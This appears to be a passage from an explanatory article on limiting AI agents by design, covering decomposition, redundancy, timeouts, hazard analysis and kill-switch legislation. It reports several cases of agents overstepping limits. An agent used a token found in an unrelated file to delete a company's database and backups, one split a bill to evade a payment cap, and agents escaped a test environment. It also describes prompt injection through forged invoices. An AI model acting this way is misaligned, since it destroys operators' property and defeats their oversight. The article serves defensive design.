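# Limiting AI Autonomy by System Design: Decomposition, Redundancy, Timeouts, Rotation and Forced Shutdown

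## What the five controls are and what they guard against

Developers can limit an AI system's autonomy by training its model to stay within bounds. They can also design the surrounding system so that the model can do little damage, however its training turned out. Long before AI, electricians and plant engineers assumed that parts would fail and designed the rest of the installation to cope. For AI, this approach consists of five controls: dividing the work among parts with little authority, adding parts that check or replace one another, ending runs after a set time, replacing or resetting components on a schedule, and shutting the system down by force.

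### Agents, harnesses and autonomy

An *AI agent* is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions through tools, accounts and files over many steps. Definitions vary, but most include both the model and the software. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools, and notes that organisations can deploy such systems with little or no human oversight. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop of four steps. The agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, and updates its memory, then repeats these steps until some condition ends the run.

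The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that passes it inputs and carries out, or refuses, the actions it proposes. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines it as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. A model alone only produces output. If it requests a payment to a supplier, the payment happens only when the harness passes the request to the bank, so a designer who controls the harness can refuse the request regardless of how the model arrived at it.

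*Autonomy* here means how much a component can do, and for how long, without approval from a person or another component. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attempts to measure both in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

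Anthropic also sampled nearly a million individual actions by customers' agents. Of these, 80% appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Humans were involved in 67% of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could not see its customers' whole systems. Even a small share of irreversible actions is a concern, since a single bad payment can be enough to cause harm.

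### The controls in an invoice system

Suppose a company has an agent that reads supplier invoices, proposes payments and can send them. The agent has access to a shared mailbox, a table of suppliers with their bank details, and the company's bank account.

*Functional decomposition* splits a task among components, each with a narrow function and only the permissions it needs. This helps contain faults, much as separate fuses keep a short in the kitchen from cutting the lights upstairs. The company could let one component read invoices without access to the bank, and another send payments without opening invoices.

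*Redundancy* means having more than one component able to do or check the same thing, so that one failure does not decide the outcome. A pumping station keeps a spare pump, for example, and a second AI model might read each invoice and compare the amounts. *Putting Limits On What AI Systems Can Do*, an article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, describes an aerospace version in which designers compare the results of three systems and use the two that are closest.

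A *timeout* is a time limit, enforced from outside the component, after which the component's run or permission ends unless renewed. The invoice agent might get ten minutes per batch. A *watchdog* is a separate timer that acts when a component stops sending a regular signal. Many industrial controllers contain one that restarts them when their program hangs.

*Rotation* means replacing or resetting components on a schedule, whether or not anyone has seen a fault. Administrators reboot servers at night to clear errors that have built up unnoticed, and the company could start a fresh agent every morning with an empty memory. Resets can also serve purposes other than safety. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that engineers added resets to one harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold.

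*Forced shutdown*, often called a kill switch, ends an agent's activity by removing what it needs to run or act, whether or not it complies. For example, an operator can stop an agent from paying invoices by cancelling its access to the bank. Typing "stop paying invoices" is a *stop request*, which works only if the agent complies.

A stop has to leave the system in a *safe state*, a condition in which it can stay without causing harm, for instance with unpaid invoices waiting in a queue for a day. The stop also has to take effect within the *time to harm*, which is the time between the first wrong action and damage that cannot be undone. With instant transfers, this may be a few seconds.

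### Faults, manipulation and overreach

The invoice agent can misread 1,200.00 as 120,000. The harness can crash halfway through a batch and, on restarting, pay the same supplier twice. These are random faults and mistakes, and an agent's loop makes them worse because errors can accumulate over its iterations, as Al-Refai and colleagues point out. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, and nothing catches its errors, a 100-step run would be free of error only about 37% of the time.

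Outsiders can also manipulate an agent. For example, a fraudster might send an invoice containing an instruction to replace a supplier's bank details, which the agent treats as an order. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. NIST lists it alongside data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and backdoors deliberately placed in a model.

An agent can also keep pursuing its task past its limits with no attacker involved, which we can call overreach. For example, an agent told to clear every overdue invoice by Friday might split a $27,000 bill into three payments to get around a limit of $10,000 per payment. NIST's notice also covers overreach, as the risk from uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives or exhibit specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose). The notice doesn't cover random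 faults because its subject is security.

Unlike a worn bearing, a fraudster searches for gaps in a system's protection, and an agent that tries one route after another to finish its task may find the same gaps without any ill intent. Engineers developed spare pumps, watchdogs and scheduled reboots only to handle random faults, so their good record there is little evidence of how well they guard against manipulation or overreach. Permission limits also come from computer security, where designers did plan for an adversary. The emergency stop falls between these cases, because engineers built it for machines that malfunction but never made it depend on the machine's cooperation.

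| Control | Original purpose | Weak point under manipulation or overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Functional decomposition | Keep a fault local; in computer security, keep a hijacked account from reaching everything | One component can pass planted text to the next |
| Redundancy | Survive the breakdown of one part | The same text can fool every copy of a model |
| Timeout and watchdog | Catch a program that hangs or falls silent | A busy agent keeps signalling, and can do harm before the limit |
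| Rotation | Clear faults that build up slowly | Files and notes can carry the problem to the replacement |
| Forced shutdown | Halt a dangerous machine at once | The agent may have access to the switch, or work running elsewhere |

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among those who answered NIST that established cybersecurity principles remain relevant to agents but need to be adapted.

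### Complexity and tight coupling

Whether a small failure stays small depends on how the parts of a system fit together. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), described this with two variables, complexity and coupling. His later encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* lists the traits of each. In a complex system, parts sit close together and share connections, there are many feedback loops, and operators learn about the state of the process only indirectly. As a result, failures can interact in ways that nobody planned and that few people can understand. A tightly coupled system has no slack. The process cannot be delayed, its steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and the only substitutes are those the designers built in.

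Complexity and tight coupling vary separately. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough that engineers can understand its failure, even if they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or withdraw a bad decision. Perrow worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and his main example was the nuclear plant. Two or three minor failures in a plant can interact before operators understand what is happening, and the lack of slack lets the result cascade.

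His model case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any one of the four on its own. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, the operators made matters worse by following their training, and over half the core melted.

Delays, buffers and separable parts make a system less tightly coupled. A delay gives people time to work out what has happened, a buffer absorbs an error before the next step depends on it, and separable parts let operators isolate a failure so that it does not spread. Perrow's example is air traffic control, where separation rules and narrow lanes loosened the coupling.

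That example became part of a dispute. A rival school, the researchers of "high reliability organisations", held that some complex and tightly coupled operations have very few accidents, and cited air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that both are loosely coupled by design. Controllers divide the sky into sectors that barely interact, limit the handoffs between them, and keep enough distance between aircraft to correct a mistake. If they are right, the safety record of air traffic control is evidence that slack improves safety, and the rival school's best cases support Perrow's view.

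An invoice system that reads, approves and pays within seconds is tightly coupled in this sense. Holding each payment overnight loosens the coupling but delays the payment by a day. Systems of several agents add a hazard that *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) calls strong coupling. Agents that are very similar and rely on one another's actions, including harmful ones, spread errors faster.

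Perrow's theory explains accidents from interacting failures, which he considered rare. He thought the preventable failure of a single component was vastly more common. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which brings this tradition to AI, stresses that many accidents happen while everything works as intended. For example, the reader component could accurately extract new bank details from a forged invoice, the supplier table could accept the update, and the payment component could then pay the fraudster's account.

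### The case against adding safeguards

Perrow concluded that precautions add complexity and so may create new kinds of accident. At Three Mile Island, one of the four failures was in a newly installed safety device. Dulac and colleagues recount that at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents* also cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Chernobyl is weaker support, because Perrow's encyclopedia article attributes it to large and avoidable mistakes.

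People also change their behaviour around safeguards. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites could raise the risk it was meant to cut. He named three ways this could happen: one error defeats every guard, guards leave the work to each other, or managers take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simplified security force on these assumptions and found support for two of the three, including the shared error. A simulation built on Sagan's hypotheses can show that they are consistent with each other, but not how often such failures occur. In the invoice example, once a second model checks every bill, the clerk might stop reading them and the finance director might raise the payment ceiling.

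Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's argument about redundancy but not his pessimism, because they think he considered only one engineering remedy. Designers can also remove a hazard, decouple parts, or fit interlocks, which physically or logically block a dangerous combination of actions. These measures often make a system simpler. Designers don't need to foresee every cause of an accident to use them, just as ships carry lifeboats without a list of all the ways they might sink. This position seems stronger, and it suggests preferring these measures to redundancy. For example, taking bank access away from the component that reads invoices removes a path to harm, whereas a second component to read them is another part that can fail.

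Still, decomposition does not always make a system simpler. Splitting one agent into five creates channels between them, and Al-Refai and colleagues warn of coordination failures and of minor errors that spread from agent to agent. The benefit depends on keeping handoffs few and narrow, as air traffic controllers do. But limiting handoffs has a drawback, since *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* lists inadequate communication between agents as a separate risk.

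### Why designers combine layers

None of the five controls covers all three risks of faults, manipulation and overreach. A timeout ends a runaway batch but does not stop a single fraudulent payment made in the first minute. A second reader catches a misplaced decimal point but may accept the same forged letterhead as the first. Designers therefore combine controls so that an error has to get past several of them before money leaves the account.

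Stacking layers brings its full benefit only if they fail independently. Two checks that each miss one bad payment in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are unrelated, but as many as one in ten if the same thing causes both to miss. A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause makes several supposedly separate components or layers fail together. Two copies of one model reading the same invoice are highly vulnerable to this, because a sentence that causes one to approve a bad payment will probably cause the other to do the same. A bank rule that refuses transfers to any account on file for less than a week does not use the invoice, so nothing written there can change the result. The rule stays independent only as long as the agent cannot edit it or the dates it relies on.

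## Deciding when the system must stop, how fast, and on whose order

Before a company builds any of these controls, it has to determine which outcomes it cannot accept, how quickly each could happen, and who has the authority to halt the system. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing work this out through hazard analysis. For an AI agent, the analysis sometimes shows that no stop could be fast enough, so the designers have to slow the agent down or remove one of its permissions.

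### Losses, hazards and constraints

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies three such methods to an imaginary AI company whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the most directly relevant to stopping a system. Leveson, who disputed Perrow's pessimism about safeguards, co-wrote the STPA handbook.

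An analyst begins with *losses*, which are outcomes that the people responsible for the system consider unacceptable. Carlucci and colleagues list six, including the loss of intellectual property and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A *constraint* is a rule, derived from a hazard, about what the system must not do.

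Hazards deserve most of the attention because designers can control them. The invoice company cannot prevent a fraudster from sending forged letters, but it can make sure that a forged letter does not lead straight to a payment. Its list might begin like this:

| Loss | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Money goes to someone the company does not owe | The agent can change a supplier's bank details and pay the new account in the same run | No payment goes to an account on file for less than a week |
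| The company loses its supplier records | The agent's login can delete the supplier table and its backups | The agent's login cannot delete either |
| A supplier stops deliveries over unpaid bills | Nobody can pay by hand while the agent is off | Two employees can always make payments without the agent |

Carlucci and colleagues write each constraint at three levels. For permissions, the basic constraint is that an agent has only those its task needs. If it has more, the system must notice and withdraw the excess permissions before the agent uses them. If the agent has already used them and caused a loss, the company must cancel any credentials the agent derived from them, remove the accounts it created and restore the settings it changed.

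The analyst then considers how each command in the system could contribute to a hazard if nobody gives it, if someone gives it needlessly or at the wrong moment, or if it ends too soon or lasts too long. For example, the safety team might kill a running agent only after it has produced something dangerous. Carlucci and colleagues generated about 250 scenarios that could explain such failures, with help from a language model whose output they checked, and grouped them into roughly 30 types. In many of them, nothing breaks, but the safety team recognises the danger and has to wait for approval, the alert sits in a queue, or an automated pipeline passes on the harmful output before the command arrives.

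Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public documents, and they acknowledge that a different team would draw up a different list. They also decline to rank the hazards, because AI companies do not publish the data needed to estimate each one's likelihood or severity. A designer can therefore use the method to identify what to guard against, but not to decide how much to spend on each hazard.

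### Comparing the stop with the time to harm

One of their hazards concerns speed: the agent acts faster than the people and programs overseeing it can notice and intervene. The matching constraint requires detection and intervention to be faster than the agent's operation for any action that matters to safety. As worded, this compares a delay with a speed, so a designer has to turn it into two durations. A stop is fast enough if

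**detection + decision + action + settling < time to harm**

Detection time runs from the first wrong action until an alert reaches the person or program that decides whether to stop the system. Decision time is how long that decision takes. Action time is how long it takes to carry out the stop, for instance by cancelling a login. Settling time is how long the system then takes to stop completely, since payments already in a queue may still go out after the agent has lost its access to the bank.

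Each figure should reflect a bad case rather than an average. If the clerk usually answers an alert within two minutes but is away for an hour at lunch, the figure should be an hour, because a fraudster can choose to act at lunchtime.

Some current monitoring is slow by this measure. Carlucci and colleagues reconstruct a typical arrangement from what OpenAI and Anthropic have published. An AI monitor reads the agent's sessions, a filter discards most of the alerts, and a person looks at some of the rest about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. That delay may be acceptable for faulty code that waits a day for release, but much too long for an instant bank transfer. If a system fails the test, Carlucci and colleagues want the agent slowed or its outputs held back until oversight catches up.

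### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, the programming tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data.

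A single command erased the database that customers relied on and the backups that Railway stored in the same volume, in 9 seconds according to Crane.

Railway's account of the command is the same. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that Railway's web dashboard delayed such deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, while the programming interface (API) carried them out at once. The agent used the API, so the delay did not apply. The gap was not new. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee explains that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

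Crane claims that Railway offered no way to restrict a token's permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that the token creation process did not make this option obvious. Under either account, the agent held far more authority than its task needed.

Crane also emphasizes the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence about why the agent acted, since a model's explanation after the event is just more text from the model. His more useful point is that the instructions already told the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked. He concludes that such instructions are only advice, and that the tokens and the API must enforce the real limits.

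Suppose PocketOS had also had a good emergency procedure, in which an alert goes out after 30 seconds, a person takes 300 seconds to decide, and revoking the agent's access takes another 20. The total is 350 seconds, not counting any settling time, which is nearly 40 times the nine seconds available. Even without the person, the alert and the revocation would take 50 seconds. By Crane's account, the nine seconds were the length of the API call, and Railway executed the command as soon as it arrived, so nobody could have stepped in between the command and the loss.

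The remaining option was to lengthen the time to harm. If Railway had held every destructive command for 600 seconds, the 350-second stop would have finished in time, with 250 seconds left for settling. Ordinary commands could still have run without delay.

However, a 600-second hold might have run out just as Crane was raising the alarm. He writes that he notified Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, and this was on a Friday afternoon, when people were at work. Railway has since extended its 48-hour hold to deletions through the API. The simplified code that Abdelwahab has published sets a future deletion time and marks the volume as scheduled, instead of deleting it immediately. A 48-hour hold that starts on a Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, so a company that closes for the weekend still needs someone to receive the alert.

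A hold protects the data only if the agent cannot shorten it and it also covers the backups. At Railway, the original command also made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and the company now delays their deletion too. Although a company can cancel a scheduled deletion, it cannot recall a customer list that an agent has already emailed to a stranger. To prevent that, the company would have to delay the email or keep the agent from accessing the list.

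Railway eventually recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, so the worst loss did not happen. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS was still running on a three-month-old backup. Crane spent that Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. The time to harm therefore depends on which losses are on the list. If the list includes a customer at the counter with no booking on file, recovering the data a few days later is too late to prevent that loss.

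### Stop conditions that a machine can test

When the time to harm is short, a program has to trigger the stop. An instruction such as "stop if the agent behaves dangerously" doesn't tell a program what to measure. A usable condition specifies a quantity, a limit, a period, a data source and a response. The invoice company's system might block further payments and page the finance manager if the bank's own log shows more than $5,000 paid within an hour to accounts added in the past 30 days. For PocketOS, a simpler rule could have held any request to delete a volume, whichever token it carried, and alerted the account's owner.

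The data should come from a log that the agent cannot write to. Carlucci and colleagues list a system's influence over the tools that monitor it as a separate hazard. The condition also has to cover missing data. If the bank's log stops arriving, the program should block payments until it returns, because otherwise anyone who breaks the log also disables the protection.

A condition can be easy to measure but track the wrong quantity. The limit of $10,000 per payment did not catch the agent that split a $27,000 bill into three payments. A limit on the total paid to each supplier per week would have caught it.

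The design must also account for false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a week, one of which is dangerous. A test that catches 99% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 will produce about 100 false alarms for each real one. If every alarm shut down the whole system, staff would soon loosen the test or switch it off. Carlucci and colleagues describe this problem in two scenarios: a needless shutdown makes people less willing to order or obey the next one, and repeated harmless alarms make them slow to respond to a real one. It makes sense to match the response to how certain the danger is. A doubtful payment can wait an hour for a clerk to check it, and only a narrow and nearly certain condition should halt the whole system.

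Stop conditions also go out of date. Carlucci and colleagues used another method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, to study how safeguards weaken even when everyone does their job reasonably well. Exceptions to the permission rules accumulate, teams remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and each reviewer gets more code to check. The same pressure for speed drives all of these changes, so several layers can weaken together in a slow form of common-cause failure. A new model can also suddenly make the old limits wrong. The study had no operational data to show how often this happens, but a company can take precautions with little effort by rechecking its stop conditions at every change of model and keeping a list of exceptions with their dates.

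### Who may trigger, override and lift a stop

Carlucci and colleagues also looked at who has authority over the controls. They combined the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with risk reports and existing laws into a description of one typical company. In it, they found an executive who may approve the temporary use of a model before its audit is complete, but nobody named as having the authority to pause or restrict a model already in use. Such people may well exist inside the companies, as the authors note, but outsiders cannot check.

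This matters because the person who orders a stop usually loses something by doing so. The scenarios include a manager who knows the safe action but would be worse off for taking it, and a group of people who each assume that someone else will act.

For this reason, a stop should be easy to start and harder to end. In the invoice company, any clerk should be able to halt payments without asking permission, and without being punished if the alarm is false. The time-to-harm rule also limits how senior the decision-maker can be. Suppose payments wait 600 seconds, the alert takes 30, cancelling access takes 20 and the queue needs 100 to settle, which leaves 450 seconds for the decision. If the finance director takes an hour to answer the phone, someone else must have the power to stop payments.

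Only a person whose own deadline does not depend on the override should be able to override a stop, for instance to let one urgent payment through. The agent should not be able to override anything, including by indirect means such as editing the dates or logs that a stop condition uses.

Restarting a stopped system should require its own test. After a loss caused by safeguards too weak for the model, Carlucci and colleagues want the model to stay off until the company has audited what it did, repaired the damage and validated the safeguards against the capabilities the model has shown. In the invoice company, the finance manager and an outside accountant might both have to approve the restart after comparing the past week's payments with the original invoices. Without such a condition, someone will probably restart the system once the backlog becomes inconvenient enough.

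### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that a human overseer can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 15 requires the same systems to withstand errors and faults, which developers may achieve through backup or fail-safe plans. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Neither article sets a time within which the stop must work, so developers have to determine it themselves.

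In the United States, the most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. Under rules that the Secretary of Homeland Security would write, a company would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, meaning the running of the model to produce outputs;
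- end users' access to the system;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider a graduated set of measures, from slowing the system or cutting its computing power, through disabling a single capability, to suspension and full shutdown. A company might also have to move dependent operations to a backup or to an earlier version of the system. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would issue the order and the company, not the government, would carry it out.

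The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

A company must report a "covered incident" to the Secretary within 15 days of learning of it. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may then order the company to take action proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model and its records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied.

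The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in effect meanwhile, and the request fails automatically if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. Fines reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company at the $500 million revenue threshold would owe a full year's revenue in 25 days. The bill sets no end date for an order and no standard for lifting one.

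This procedure is slow by the time-to-harm rule. The Secretary has to determine that an incident has happened and consult two other officials before the company begins to act. An order could help against harm that continues for days, such as repeated attacks by criminals using a model. The company would have to act on its own against faster harm, using the capability that the bill requires it to maintain. But the bill does not require regular drills, and audits come only after an order, so a company could discover during an emergency that its switch does not work.

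The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take office on 3 January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. It has some Republican support beyond Moran. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Representative Brett Guthrie backed a required kill switch at an event in October.

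Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

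Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would instead let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and said a larger AI package could reach a floor vote in December. By 26 November his co-sponsor had published an outline of changes, but the revised text had not appeared.

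In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful AI models to be able to shut them down promptly and fully. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order to study the idea again (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). The order gave state agencies until 16 November to report on whether a mandatory kill switch is feasible (The Korea Times, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, 2026), but it does not require any company to install one. The state announced its panel of experts on 23 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The same day, Oregon's governor ordered new safeguards for the AI that the state buys, with a kill switch under consideration for certain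 systems.

### Incidents that begin inside a test

The Secretary's power under the AI Kill Switch Act depends on the definition of a covered incident, of which there are four kinds. In the first, a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down. In the second, it acts in a way nobody intended and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. In the third, it conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. All four count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.

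This exclusion is sensible because laboratories test models to find out whether they will resist shutdown or hide what they are doing, and companies would have reason to test less if every such finding could lead to a federal order. The exclusion rightly covers a case in which a model tries to disable its oversight in a sealed test and nothing leaves the laboratory.

The breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, in which agents built on OpenAI models escaped a test environment, is harder to classify. The sponsors cite it as a reason for the bill, and the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems it caused. But the breach began during an internal evaluation of the models' hacking ability, as Broadband Breakfast points out, so OpenAI could argue that it was not a covered incident.

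The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that an agent breaking into another company's systems has left that environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. A court could accept either reading, so it would be better to settle the question before an emergency.

The thresholds create another gap. Broadband Breakfast reports that the test used a model OpenAI had not yet released, so the model had no outside customers and earned nothing in the previous year. If the revenue threshold applies to each model separately, even a newly released model would be exempt until at least the following January, because only revenue from the previous calendar year counts. The Secretary can fix this through the bill's regular updates to the definitions of covered companies and covered technology.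 But only Congress could change the testing exclusion, because the bill does not let the Secretary update the definition of a covered incident. Limiting the exclusion to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment would protect honest testing while keeping a breach like the one at Hugging Face under the rules.

The loss-of-control category, by contrast, may be too broad because it has no minimum level of damage. An agent that deletes the wrong folder while trying to help has arguably pursued a goal its operator did not intend, so a literal reading could require a report on every such mistake. The category is also hard to turn into a stop condition, because a program can count deleted files but cannot measure whether a goal was unintended.

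### Whether a government should have the power to order a stop

Supporters argue that companies cannot be the only ones deciding when to stop a system, because they lose revenue and customers when they shut it down. The incentive problem that Carlucci and colleagues describe for a single manager also applies to a whole company. Lieu's office points out that developers of powerful models currently have no duty to maintain a working means of intervention, and that the Department of Commerce had to make awkward use of an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. By this argument, the government already orders shutdowns when it is worried enough, and a dedicated law would at least add defined triggers, an appeal and a report to Congress.

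Some supporters expect commercial benefits too. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network compares a kill switch to the brakes that allow a car to go fast, and predicts that companies able to stop their agents will win more customers. If he is right, companies have a reason to build the switch without a law. His argument supports having a kill switch more than it supports letting the government order its use.

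The main objection is that shutting a model down could disrupt hospitals, banks or power companies that may have come to depend on it. Paul asked in the Senate whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His example fits Kennedy's broad mandate better than Lieu's bill, whose thresholds exclude most software makers. But a prescription tool could run on a model that Lieu's bill does cover, and would then fail if that model were shut down. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and the graduated measures include transfers to a backup system. A transfer helps only if the hospital has already arranged a backup, which the bill does not require.

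It is less clear whether companies can meet the requirement. It seems achievable for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, since the company already controls the machines and the accounts. But a company cannot stop copies that other people have downloaded and run themselves. The bill makes the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, a factor in deciding which systems to cover, but it provides no way to recall weights once they are released.

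Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks before Congress imposed broad requirements, and Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. Their disagreement matters less for the duty to maintain a shutdown capability, which does little harm if nobody uses it, than for the power to order a shutdown. A mistaken order could cut off a hospital, and the unsettled definitions would do the most damage when applied to this power.

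## Dividing the work so that no AI component can do much alone

A shutdown comes after something has gone wrong. Functional decomposition limits the damage a component can do before the shutdown, because the component can misuse only the access it has. In computer security, granting only the permissions a job requires has long been called *least privilege*.

### Splitting the invoice agent

The invoice agent had access to the mailbox, the supplier table and the bank. The company could replace it with four components:

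| Component | Built from | Access | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | AI model | Mailbox, read-only | Supplier number, invoice number, amount, currency, due date |
| Proposer | AI model | The reader's output and the cash forecast | Which invoices to pay, and on what day |
| Checker | Ordinary code | Supplier table, orders, deliveries and past payments, all read-only | Approve, refuse or hold for a clerk |
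| Payer | Ordinary code | Supplier table, read-only, and the bank's payment service | One payment per approval |

Neither AI model can reach the bank, and the programs that release money follow fixed rules. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends the same arrangement, in which a model proposes actions and ordinary software, called an "execution gateway", validates them. In the paper's example, an agent looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. If a battery overheats, the agent can run a simulation and reduce the vehicle's power within preset limits, a change that can be undone. If any check fails, nothing happens to the vehicle and a person takes over.

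The reader sends the proposer a form instead of a message. Each field has a type and a range that a program can test. For example, the amount must be a number between 0.01 and 10,000, and the supplier number must already exist. A sentence such as "the director has approved this, pay today" fits none of the fields, so it never reaches the proposer. Adding a free-text field for comments would let such sentences through.

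A value can have the right type and still be wrong. If the reader records 1,200 as 9,200, the form accepts the wrong amount. The checker catches the error by comparing the amount with the purchase order and the delivery record, which the sender of the invoice does not control.

The form also has no field for bank details. The payer looks up the account in the supplier table, which neither model can edit, and a clerk changes an account only after phoning the supplier on the number already on file. The payer attaches a unique number to each payment order so that the bank ignores repeats if the payer crashes halfway through a batch and restarts.

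Each component also needs its own identity. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic keys and rejecting any agent that is missing from a central register. They also recommend checking permissions at every request instead of only at start-up. In their example, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent that has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments. These actions look legitimate in the logs because a trusted agent carried them out, which delays detection.

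Security engineers call this a *confused deputy*, a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. If the components have separate identities, the bank can refuse a payment order from the reader, and the log shows where the order came from.

Separate identities don't help if one component can find another's password. The agent at PocketOS found its powerful token by searching files it could read. The invoice company should therefore store the bank's credentials where only the payer can read them.

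A forged letter can no longer redirect a payment on its own, however convincing it is, but some fraud is still possible. A dishonest supplier can overbill up to the value of a real order, and an employee can enter a false account in the supplier table.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

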